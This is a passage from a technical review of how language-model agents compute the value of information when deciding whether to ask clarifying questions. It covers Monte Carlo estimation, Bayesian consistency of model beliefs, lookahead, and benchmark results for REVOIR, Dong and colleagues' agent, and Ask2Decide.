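$$\varepsilon^{-2-1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, usually between 1/2 and 1, describes how quickly the bias shrinks as the inner samples grow. For an ordinary average, the cost grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. With nested sampling it takes between 8 and 16 times as many. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, compared with 100 for an ordinary average.

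Heath and Baio (2017), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo*, give typical sizes of about 1,000 simulated trials with at least 600 inner draws each, which comes to 600,000 or more runs of the economic model. To get a reference value for a chemotherapy trial, they used 100,000 simulated trials with 100,000 inner draws each, which took about 60 days.

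Heath and Baio's shortcut simulates fewer than 100 trials, spread evenly over the plausible range. It measures how much each trial reduces the uncertainty about which treatment is better, and uses the average reduction to estimate the VOI. With 500,000 simulations, one estimate took about two minutes. The shortcut is unreliable when the VOI is small, because the uncertainty is then nearly the same before and after the trial, and simulation noise can exceed the difference. Heath and Baio therefore recommend first calculating an upper bound on the VOI by assuming perfect information about the quantities the trial would measure, and using the shortcut only if that bound is high.

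Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces the computation without this restriction. It starts with a biased estimate from a small inner sample and adds a series of corrections. Each correction estimates how much the result would change if the inner sample were twice as large. The corrections shrink as the inner samples grow, so the ones that take the most computation need few repetitions.

The program calculates a correction by splitting a sample into two halves. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 6 in the first half, and 5 and 8 in the second. The best values in the two halves, 7 and 8, average 7.5. Over the whole sample, the actions are worth 6 and 7, so the best value is 7. Doubling the sample has removed 0.5 of upward bias. If the same action had been best in both halves, the correction would have been 0.

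Hironaka and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions their multilevel method brings the amount of computation back to order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Goda uses the same corrections to remove the bias entirely. With a sample of one interpretation, the estimated value of the best action is, on average, the value of acting with perfect information. With an infinite sample, it is the value of acting now. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two, which equals the sum of the average decreases each time the sample doubles from one to infinity. Goda's program picks one doubling at random, computes its correction and divides by the probability of picking it. The average over many repetitions has no bias, although a single result can be far off.

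The assumptions behind these guarantees fail when a language model is the sampler. Hironaka and colleagues assume independent draws from a known distribution, a known probability for each observation, and a function that gives the exact value of each treatment. A language agent usually gets its interpretations as a list, in which each item depends on the earlier ones, and its answer probabilities and value scores come from a model that may be wrong.

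More samples cannot correct a model's bias. Suppose a scorer rates deletions 1 point too high on average, with a typical random error of 2 points. Averaging four scores gives a typical error of 1.41 points, and averaging 100 gives 1.02, but averaging more scores never brings it below 1.

### Beliefs that do not average back

In the first section's example, the computed VOI was negative because the model's revised beliefs did not average back to its original belief. The same fault can make a useless question look valuable, and that error is harder to notice.

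Suppose the agent gives two interpretations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a correct guess is worth 1. It simulates two equally likely answers to a question and prompts the model for a new belief after each. The model returns 0.9 and 0.1 after one answer, and 0.7 and 0.3 after the other. The value of acting now is 0.6 and the average value after the answer is 0.8, so the estimated VOI is 0.2. But the agent would guess the first interpretation after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. The estimate is positive only because, before the user has said anything, the average probability of the first interpretation rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

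The agent can avoid this by keeping its interpretations fixed and prompting only for the probability of each answer under each interpretation. A program then applies Bayes' rule. Provided the answer probabilities for each interpretation add up to 1, the revised beliefs must average back to the original:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,b_y(\theta)=\sum_y b(\theta)\,p(y\mid q,\theta)=b(\theta).$$

Suppose the model predicts a "yes" with probability 0.75 under the first interpretation and 0.25 under the second. The overall probability of a "yes" is 0.55. The probability of the first interpretation rises to 0.82 after a "yes" and falls to 0.33 after a "no", for a weighted average of 0.6. Here the answer does change the best guess, and the VOI is 0.15.

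The identity holds even if the model's answer probabilities are wrong, so this method guarantees consistency but not accuracy. The method also becomes unreliable when an answer rules out most of the listed interpretations. Hironaka and colleagues reweight fixed draws in the same way and warn that the calculation becomes unstable if almost all the draws get a weight near zero. An agent with five interpretations may have only one left after a specific reply, and will then treat that one as certain.

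If the agent has to re-prompt, for example because free-text replies suggest new interpretations, it can at least correct the baseline by averaging the revised beliefs and calculating the value of acting now from that average. In the example above, the average beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, so acting now is worth 0.8 and the VOI is correctly 0. The same correction changes the VOI of −0.14 in the first section to 0. However, each question then has its own estimate of the agent's current beliefs, which makes comparisons between questions less reliable.

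Choudhury and colleagues argue that the simulated update should match the one the agent will make after the real answer. An agent that plans with Bayes' rule but then re-prompts predicts beliefs it will not hold. The earlier comparison of BED-LLM with and without its filter suggests how much the choice of update matters. Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and topic, removing the filter cut the success rate from 71% to 27%, slightly below the 30% for a model that wrote questions without calculating anything. Both versions used the same calculation, so it did not make up for poor beliefs.

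### Whether language models update like Bayesians

Many researchers had suggested that a language model reading examples in its prompt performs something close to Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of this idea called the martingale property. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a model's prediction should stay the same on average after it generates further observations and adds them to its prompt. The generated observations contain no new information about the world, so any systematic change is an error, which they call an introspective hallucination. An agent that simulates an answer and then re-prompts for its belief can make the same error.

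In one experiment, the models saw 50 results from a biased coin and continued the sequence. Most models passed the test over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. In a task with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues deliberately used simple artificial data and tested predictions of the next observation, which is a different task from judging what a user meant.

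Later studies moved closer to testing stated beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns the property into a regression test. Researchers collect many pairs of beliefs, before and after reasoning, and check whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the change, which it can't for a Bayesian. A positive relationship means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already favoured, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.4. A designer could run this test on an agent's simulated answers without knowing what any user meant.

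*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' belief changes and the changes required by Bayes' rule. The models could update their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way, but they got worse at it over long interactions. An agent may therefore estimate VOI less reliably at its eighth question than at its first.

A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other without any new evidence. If a forecaster gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.1 and pay out at most 1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a share price on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit against it averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% on only six occasions.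 Inconsistencies of that size would matter to an agent only when the VOI is very close to the penalty for asking.

The most recent evidence is much more favourable to the models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian answers in invented worlds where an agent runs experiments to identify a protein. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate programs for updating beliefs, such as BED-LLM's, may no longer be necessary.

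In the protein worlds, the experimenters set the starting probabilities and the rules that generate the observations. An agent considering a clarifying question is given neither with the user's request. Reasoning about every simulated answer also takes a lot of compute, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. The agent could instead reason once, to estimate the answer probabilities, and leave the updates to a program.

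### Missing actions

An incomplete list of actions can distort the VOI in either direction. Suppose the agent with the old reports considers archiving them and deleting the duplicates, but its list omits deleting everything. If the answer to the question about keeping reports is "no", the best action on its list is to archive, worth 6. If the answer is "yes", archiving is worth 8.8. The average is 7.4, the same as the value of acting now, so the agent computes a VOI of 0 when the true figure is 2.0.

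The opposite error can occur when the agent proposes new actions after each simulated answer. Suppose it starts with only the two kinds of deletion, the better of which is worth 2.8, and adds archiving after a simulated "yes". The average value after the answer is 9.4, so the VOI seems to be 6.6. But 4.6 of this comes from adding archiving, which the agent could have done without asking the user. With a penalty of 3, the agent would ask a question worth only 2.0.

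The remedy is for the agent to pool every action it proposed, before or after any simulated answer, and score them all under its current belief as well. This requires more scoring but no more simulated answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work out when asking is worthwhile for an agent that finds its actions by sampling. The earlier account of their bound assumed that each proposal had some chance of being exactly the best action, but the full version also allows for proposals that are nearly as good. Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, and suppose that after each answer the model makes $K$ independent proposals, each with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of being within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible action.

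All $K$ proposals miss with a probability of at most $\delta^K$, and the agent then loses at most $D$. Otherwise it loses at most $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta^K)+D\,\delta^K=\varepsilon+(D-\varepsilon)\,\delta^K.$$

If the exact VOI is larger than this, asking and then choosing among the sampled actions has a higher expected value, before subtracting any penalty for asking, than taking even the best possible action now.

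In the reports example, values run from −20 to 10, so $D$ is 30. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.5 and $\delta$ be 0.5.

| Proposals after each answer | Largest expected loss | Is a VOI of 2.0 large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.25 | No |
| 3 | 4.19 | No |
| 4 | 2.34 | No |
| 5 | 1.42 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.62 | Yes |

With a penalty of 1 for asking, the loss has to be below 1.0, which takes six proposals. An agent that makes a single proposal, as REVOIR does when it answers questions, gets the guarantee before subtracting the penalty only if that proposal is nearly the best about 95% of the time. The bound assumes the worst possible result whenever no proposal is nearly the best, so asking can still be worthwhile where the table has a "no".

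The loss shrinks this quickly only if the proposed actions are independent. Actions sampled from a single prompt tend to share the same misunderstanding, as questions do. Asking for different kinds of actions, such as a reversible one and waiting, would probably help more than sampling the same prompt again.

### Looking only one question ahead

Because one-step lookahead treats each question as the last, it misses questions that are worth asking only because of the next one.

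Suppose a user tells an agent to "set up my meeting with Priya on Thursday". The user and Priya will each be in London or New York that day, and all four combinations are equally likely. If they are in the same city, an ordinary meeting room is worth 10 and a video call is worth nothing. If they are in different cities, the values are reversed. A room with a video link is worth 6 in either case.

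If the agent acts without asking anything, it should book the room with the link, for a value of 6. If it learns only where the user will be, the chance that Priya is in the same city is still one half. The room without the link and the call are then each worth 5, so the agent still books the room with the link. Asking only about Priya doesn't change the choice either. Knowing both answers raises the value to 10, a gain of 4. With a penalty of 1 per question, the agent should ask both, for a net gain of 2, but an agent that looks only one question ahead asks neither, because each question has a VOI of 0 on its own.

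If the numbers are exact and the agent can only ask or take a final action, valuing a question as if the agent must act right after the answer always leads to too few questions. A question that is worth its penalty under that assumption is worth at least as much when the agent can ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their estimate myopic because it ignores the option of asking more.

A short horizon can also make an agent ask too soon, when it could first learn something by other means. In the household experiments, REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts making breakfast. Suppose a question about milk has a penalty of 1, and its answer is worth 4 if the kitchen has two kinds of milk and nothing if it has one. If both cases are equally likely, asking at once gains 1 on average. Opening the fridge first, and asking only if there are two kinds, gains 1.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues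 leave mixing questions with actions to future work.

The easiest way to fix the meeting problem is to ask a combined question: "Which cities will you and Priya be in on Thursday?" Its one-step VOI is 4, so the ordinary calculation can identify it as useful, and it probably takes the user less effort than two separate questions. But the model has to generate the question first, which is less likely if the prompt asks for short, simple questions.

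Another remedy is to search further ahead. *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, by Hu and colleagues (2024), was an early system that did this. It starts from a set of possibilities, such as a list of diseases. A language model proposes several questions and predicts which possibilities fit each answer. It then proposes follow-up questions for every resulting subset and repeats this for a few turns, producing a tree of simulated conversations. The program scores each split by its information gain, adds up the gains along each branch and carries the expected totals back to the first question. It asks the question with the highest expected total, removes the possibilities that the real answer rules out, and builds a new tree.

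The system improved the success rate by an average of 38.1% over direct prompting in tests on medical diagnosis, troubleshooting and 20 Questions. These tests used models that are now several generations old. The gain also doesn't show how much the deeper search contributed, because Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM improved greatly on direct prompting without searching beyond the next question.

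As with the exact calculation, the tree soon becomes too large to search in full. With five questions per turn and five simulated answers to each, it has 25 branches after one turn, 625 after two and 15,625 after three. If the agent scores one action under five interpretations at the end of each branch, looking three turns ahead requires 78,125 value scores for a single decision. Yes/no questions reduce the three-turn tree to 1,000 branches.

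Deeper trees also accumulate the errors described above. At every turn, the program picks the best of several noisy estimates, which biases the value upward. If the VOI estimates for follow-up questions have a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing the best of five equally good ones inflates the branch's value by 0.58 on average. Averaging over the user's possible answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove this bias. If the agent re-prompts for its beliefs along each branch, they can also drift further from the original beliefs with every simulated turn. A system that searches three turns ahead may therefore ask too many questions, even in cases where a one-step agent would ask too few.

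Some researchers train a model to plan a whole series of questions, which avoids building a tree during the conversation. Without such training, the agent can search only when searching might help. In the meeting example, perfect information is worth 4 and the best single question is worth 0. This gap of 4 exceeds the penalty of 2 for asking two questions, so the agent has reason to search one turn further. If perfect information were worth only 1.5, no pair of questions could make up for the penalty, and the agent could book the room with the video link without searching.

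## Tests of complete procedures

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of the procedure at a time. Two teams have tested complete agents that estimate the VOI of questions during a conversation and then ask or act. Dong and colleagues used listed possibilities and closed answers, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used free text. Neither team had its agent talk to real users.

### Animals, diagnoses, flights and shopping

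Dong and colleagues used two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on four tasks. Two are the guessing tasks described earlier, in which identifying the right animal out of 100 is worth 1 and the right disease out of 15 is worth 10. The disease cases come from real conversations between doctors and patients. The other two involve flights and shopping.

- **Flights.** The agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new ones the user will prefer. A hidden reward function based on eight features, such as price and airline, scores the prediction.
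- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product in WebShop, a simulated online store. The researchers removed details such as size and colour from the instructions, and GPT-4o scored how well the purchase matched the intended product.

The researchers compared the VOI agent with four simpler ones. One never asked a question, one asked a fixed number, one decided for itself when to stop, and one asked until its stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several settings for the number and the threshold. Comparing VOI with the best setting is a demanding test, because a designer would rarely know it in advance.

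The table shows the final scores after subtracting a penalty of 0.01 or 0.05 per question. The combined scores for animals and diagnosis match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Task and model | VOI, penalty 0.01 | Best alternative | VOI, penalty 0.05 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 (20 questions) | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
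| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% threshold) | 0.52 | 0.54 (never asks) |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 7.38 | 5.96 (model decides) | 4.05 | 3.79 (model decides) |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.28 | 0.24 (90% threshold) | 0.23 | 0.21 (model decides) |
| Shopping, Gemini | 0.57 | 0.57 (4 questions) | 0.50 | 0.51 (70% threshold) |

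VOI won seven of the 12 comparisons, tied two and narrowly lost three. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they do not list the 20. A separate test of different penalties, described below, contains two larger losses, so their count must treat some small losses as matches.

The VOI agent often needed fewer questions for the same result. With GPT-4.1, it earned a flight reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while the fixed schedule needed four to do the same. It also diagnosed 78% of cases correctly after about eight questions, as the fixed schedule did after ten.

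Some of the VOI agent's gains came from asking better questions, as well as from deciding better when to stop. With Gemini, it diagnosed 55% of cases correctly after 7.6 questions, compared with 30% for ten fixed questions. The paper describes its questions as predefined, but under the published prompts for the guessing games, the model writes five candidate questions each turn and the VOI agent ranks them. The simpler agents ask the single question the model writes. Testing an agent that ranked the same five candidates but stopped after a fixed number of questions would show how much the stopping rule adds.

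### Questions that cost more than they gained

The test of different penalties used Gemini on the combined guessing task.

| Penalty per question | VOI | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% threshold) | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% threshold) | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (5 questions) | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% threshold) | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) | −0.96 |

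The paper highlights the gain of 1.36 and calls the setting high-cost, but a penalty of 0.05 is the middle of the range, and VOI lost at the two highest penalties. The scores also differ from those in the first table, which gives Gemini 4.05 instead of 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 and a lead of only 0.26. Never asking scores 0.70 in the paper's detailed results and 0 here. Different runs might explain these differences, but the size of the gain is uncertain either way. The abstract of the version Dong and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 repeats the claim of up to 1.36 points.

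The agent could have avoided the loss at 0.20 by never asking. An agent that knows the true VOI asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The short horizon can't explain the loss, because with accurate estimates it makes the agent ask too few questions. The agent probably lost because it overestimated the VOI, although the experiment didn't test this directly and some of the loss could be chance.

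An example game in the paper supports this explanation. When a correct guess is worth 1 and a question has $M$ possible answers, coherent beliefs put a limit on its VOI:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_y\max_\theta b(\theta)\,p(y\mid q,\theta)-\max_\theta b(\theta)\le(M-1)\max_\theta b(\theta).$$

Each term in the sum is at most the probability of the current best guess. If that probability is 5%, a yes/no question is worth at most 0.05. In this game the simulated answer could also be "maybe", which raises the limit to 0.10. After the first question in the example, the model's confidence was 5% and the reported VOI was 0.26. The confidence may come from a different prompt than the beliefs used to compute the VOI, so the comparison is not exact, but 0.26 is far above 0.10.

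With an estimate of 0.26, the agent would ask even at a penalty of 0.20. A few yes/no questions leave many of the 100 animals possible, so the agent would incur the penalties and still usually guess wrong.

The same overestimation may have helped at lower penalties. If all 100 animals are equally likely, the first yes/no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. An accurate one-step agent would value that question at 0.01, which is less than a penalty of 0.05, so it would guess immediately. The actual agent with GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions at that penalty and identified 74% of the animals. Its overestimates probably made up for looking only one question ahead.

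In other tasks, the agent sometimes asked too many questions and sometimes too few. In the shopping task with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05, its questions raised its score by 0.07 before penalties, but the penalties came to about 0.09. In the flight task at the same penalty, it asked an average of 0.8 questions and scored 0.25. It would have scored 0.28 if it had asked 1.5, as it did when the penalty was 0.01.

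### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent, REVOIR, without giving it a list of possible meanings. The benchmark, CondAmbigQA, has 2,000 ambiguous trivia questions, each with a set of possible meanings. The test set has 380 question-meaning pairs. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who knew the intended meaning, and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The simplest interactive competitor was ReAct, an agent that writes a sentence of reasoning and then either asks or answers. A resampling version draws several ReAct responses at each turn, takes a vote among them on whether to ask or answer, and has a model pick the best response from the winning side. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B for conversations that ended with the agent's answer.

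| Method | Questions | Correctness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | not reported |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| ReAct, 5 samples | 5.3 | 0.545 | 18,900 |
| ReAct, 10 samples | 5.0 | 0.553 | 33,600 |
| ReAct, 15 samples | 5.3 | 0.548 | 52,300 |
| ReAct, 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 73,900 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21,500 |

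With its smallest word budget, REVOIR was about as correct as ReAct and asked half as many questions, but it used four times as many tokens. With the largest budget, it was slightly more correct than ReAct. Drawing 20 samples scored 0.011 higher than REVOIR but used 3.4 times as many tokens. The resampling scores rise, fall and rise again as the number of samples grows, so differences of about 0.01 may be mostly noise.

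The reference answer scored 0.995 when copied exactly, but only 0.62 when the model put it in its own words. REVOIR's best score is therefore nearly halfway between the score for answering directly and the 0.62 for the reworded reference answer.

Which method is best depends on how much each question burdens the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each question and find that REVOIR beats the other interactive methods when the penalty is above 0.008, but they leave the direct answer out of this comparison. At its smallest budget, REVOIR gains 0.042 over a direct answer by asking 1.94 questions, or about 0.022 per question. If the penalty is higher than that, a direct answer is better than any REVOIR setting they tested. REVOIR might have asked fewer questions with a smaller word budget.

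With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more correct than every version of ReAct. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of ReAct to ask questions, using the smaller Llama model, but it scored only 0.45, lower than answering directly. They suggest that its training rewarded questions that made the terse reference answer more probable, which may not be the ones that lead to good answers.

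### When users can correct the answer

In a second version of the test, the user could reject an answer and send a one-sentence correction, up to five times. REVOIR then asked fewer questions at every word budget. With the largest budget, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. With the smallest, it went from 1.9 questions to 1.0 question and 1.25 corrections, which is slightly more work for the user. The combined number of questions and corrections fell at the other six budgets.

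ReAct instead asked more questions, going from 3.8 to 4.5, although its prompt stated that it could answer sooner and rely on corrections. It also received 0.6 corrections. The two agents were about equally correct, at 0.56 to 0.57, so REVOIR's advantage was that users had to reply two to four times instead of five.

These totals count answering a question and correcting the agent as equal effort. To correct the agent, however, a user must first read a wrong answer and notice the mistake. This is easy when the user knows what they meant by a trivia question, but it would be harder with a long report or a set of changed files.

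### More reasoning, fewer questions

A model that reasons for longer does not necessarily notice ambiguity and ask about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the low setting, ReAct asked very few questions. Its correctness improved only a little and did not rise steadily with effort. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

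They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. Alternatively, more reasoning may make questions less necessary, because the model can recall more facts or write an answer that fits several meanings. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also used small models on trivia, where guessing wrong does little harm.

REVOIR ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. It uses its extra computation to compare asking with answering, which may explain why it kept asking when the reasoning agents stopped.

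### Covering several interpretations at once

The least favorable result for REVOIR came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With this model's reasoning set above the minimal level, answering directly beat every interactive method. Its answers were much longer than the other models' answers and often covered several meanings of the question, as in the earlier example about the actors who played Santa.

An agent can therefore cover several films in one answer instead of asking or guessing. Suppose it gives four versions of the film probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Naming the right actor is worth 10, and asking which version the user means subtracts 1.5. Each additional film in the answer subtracts 0.4 if the entries are short, or 1 if they are long.

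| Response | Value with short entries | Value with long entries |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely film only | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Two most likely films | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Three most likely films | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| All four films | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Ask, then answer | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The agent should list all four films if the entries are short and ask if they are long. In general, an answer that covers $N$ interpretations is better than a perfectly informative question if the penalty for reading the other $N-1$ entries is smaller than the penalty for asking.

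The VOI rule can handle this without changes. A covering answer is one more action in the table, and it raises the value of acting now. In the example with short entries, that value goes from 6.0 to 8.8, so even perfect information is worth only 1.2, which is less than the penalty. But the agent must have the covering answer in its list of actions. REVOIR writes one answer at a time in this task, and its prompt includes an instruction to consider which interpretation fits best before answering. It may therefore never compare a covering answer with a question.

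Physical and digital actions can also cover several interpretations, as the meeting room with a video link and archiving the old reports did in the earlier examples. An agent that finds such compromises has less need to ask for clarification.

Gemini's result does not establish that users prefer long answers, because the judge did not penalize length and was instructed to reward extra depth. Adjusting the scores for effort doesn't fix this, because the adjustment counts questions and corrections but not words. Even REVOIR's own cost formula would not have penalized the answer about Santa, which has about 75 words, because the formula penalizes only words beyond the first 100.

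The successful direct answers also used more reasoning than REVOIR, which ran at Gemini's minimal level, so part of their advantage may come from better recall of the facts. A fairer test would give both methods the same reasoning level and subtract a reading cost from each answer's score.

### Household tasks

The second REVOIR experiment used ADAPT, the simulated kitchen with 16 test users and eight breakfast tasks. The ranges in the table cover both users whose preferences were available for training or as examples and users who were held out. REVOIR's results are for the versions that track each preference separately.

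| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks before acting | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Agent that knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR asked about two questions and did better than a fine-tuned agent that asked ten and an always-asking agent that asked 22. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other agents' results from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The always-asking agent had no example profiles, so it is most fairly compared with REVOIR without examples, which did about as well with a tenth of the questions. The comparison with the fine-tuned agent is more even because that agent had learned from the same group of users that supplied REVOIR's examples.

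The VOI calculation improved results only when the agent also had a better description of what users might want. Without examples, the versions of REVOIR that tracked whole profiles did no better than ReAct, even though they used the same rule for asking as the more successful versions.

The experiment is also a weak test of how well REVOIR weighs the user's effort, because the penalty for each question was only 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points of satisfied preferences. The agent still stopped after about two questions, so it estimated that another would add less than that. The agent that knew all the preferences did 7 to 16 points better. Some of that gap may reflect planning rather than missing information, but REVOIR probably stopped too early. Noisy scores could cause this, because the agent stops the first time that acting looks as good as asking, so a single error in favor of acting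 can end the questioning.

### Model calls and tokens

Estimating VOI with free-text answers takes many model calls. Suppose an agent has $N$ interpretations and $Q$ questions, simulates one answer for each combination, and considers one action at a time. If it makes a separate call for each score, as REVOIR's description for trivia questions implies, one decision requires the following calls.

1. One call proposes the interpretations and $N$ calls weight them.
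2. One call writes an answer for acting now and $N$ calls score it.
3. One call writes all the questions.
4. For each of the $QN$ combinations, one call simulates the user's reply, $N$ calls revise the weights, one call writes a new answer and $N$ calls score it.

The total is

$$3+2N+QN(2N+2).$$

Five interpretations and five questions take 313 calls. Doubling the questions to ten would take 613 calls, while doubling the interpretations instead would take 1,123, because the number of interpretations appears twice in the main term. If users can correct the answer, simulating the corrections adds $N(2N+2)$ calls, or 60 with five interpretations.

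The reported token counts are far too low for this many calls. At its smallest word budget, REVOIR asks roughly two questions per conversation, so it makes about three decisions, which require more than 900 calls in total. The reported total of 10,600 tokens would allow fewer than 12 tokens per call, but the fixed instructions for scoring an answer are about 140 words long. Repeating those instructions for the 130 scores in a single decision would take over 20,000 input tokens, while the reported input for this setting is 7,000.

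ReAct's 2,600 tokens, by contrast, are plausible for about five calls. REVOIR's figures may leave out some of the planning, count repeated text once, or come from a program that combines many of the calls. Until someone explains the difference, the comparison with resampling is uncertain, because REVOIR's advantage there depends on using fewer tokens.

A designer can reduce the number of calls by scoring all the interpretations in one prompt. Each simulated answer then needs four calls, for a total of $5+4QN$, or 105 with five interpretations and five questions. The simulated conversations are independent, so the agent can run them in parallel, and the user waits for only a few sequential steps. But scores from a shared prompt may influence each other, and running calls in parallel doesn't make them cheaper.

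Closed answers reduce the number of calls much more. In the guessing games of Dong and colleagues, the agent can predict the answer to a question for every animal or disease on the list in one call. If it then re-estimates its belief once for each of $M$ possible answers, a decision takes about $2+Q(1+M)$ calls for $Q$ questions, or 17 for five yes/no questions. Adding candidates makes the prompts longer but doesn't increase the number of calls. Because the rewards are fixed, the agent also doesn't need to score any actions.

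### Longer tasks and real people

Neither experiment included an action that could do lasting damage, such as deleting files. A wrong diagnosis only lost the agent 10 points. The tests therefore don't show how well the sampled procedure handles rare disasters, where missing interpretations and compressed scores can each make it act too soon.

In the kitchen, REVOIR asks its questions before acting, but in many real tasks the agent also discovers what it needs to know along the way. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested questions in the middle of customer-service tasks. Each time the agent used a tool, such as looking up an order, a separate model could then ask the simulated user a question. A version trained to ask informative questions raised the average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, with 1.3 questions per task.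 The same model without this training asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Neither version calculated VOI while the agent was working, so the result shows only that well-chosen questions can help in the middle of a task.

In November, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a newer benchmark that directly measures the value of each missing fact. An agent makes plans such as delivery routes or staff schedules. An operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, for instance that one driver has to be back by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent can't just ask whether there are any other constraints.

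Because each task is a mathematical optimization problem, a program can calculate how much a fact matters. Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the loss from plan $x$ in problem $\theta$, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that cannot work. If $\theta_0$ is the problem without a fact and $\theta_1$ the problem with it, the fact's value is

$$\Delta=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\,\ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

This is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. It uses the worse of the two cases, whereas VOI uses an average, so it needs no probabilities. It is zero when one plan is best in both cases. In a candy-blending task, for example, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about the price would not improve the plan.

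The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each trip has a value of 0 when the agent knows only its records, but 0.141 once it knows the other missing facts. A one-step calculation made before the agent knew those other facts would give the limit no value, just as the agent in the meeting example saw no value in asking about only one person's city.

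Tang and colleagues tested four frontier models on 43 tasks and let them decide what to ask. When the models had all the facts, their first plans were unworkable in 5–28% of tasks. When they had to ask for missing facts, the share rose to 58–98%. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that would not, so they were only slightly better at finding useful information than useless information. An agent that calculated VOI might do better, but nobody has yet run one on these tasks.

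The study also included 19 people, who acted as the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, their replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. REVOIR's simulations assume a useful correction after every mistake, which would make an agent too quick to act before asking. With the same agent on 22 tasks, however, fewer first plans were unworkable when people answered the questions (33%) than when the simulated operator did (48%).

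## Training a model to predict the value of a question

REVOIR needs about 300 model calls each time it decides whether to ask about a trivia question, and it reuses none of that work for the next user. A designer can instead do the sampling in advance by simulating many conversations, recording how much each question improved the result, and training a small predictor on the records. The agent then only has to run the predictor when it talks to a real user.

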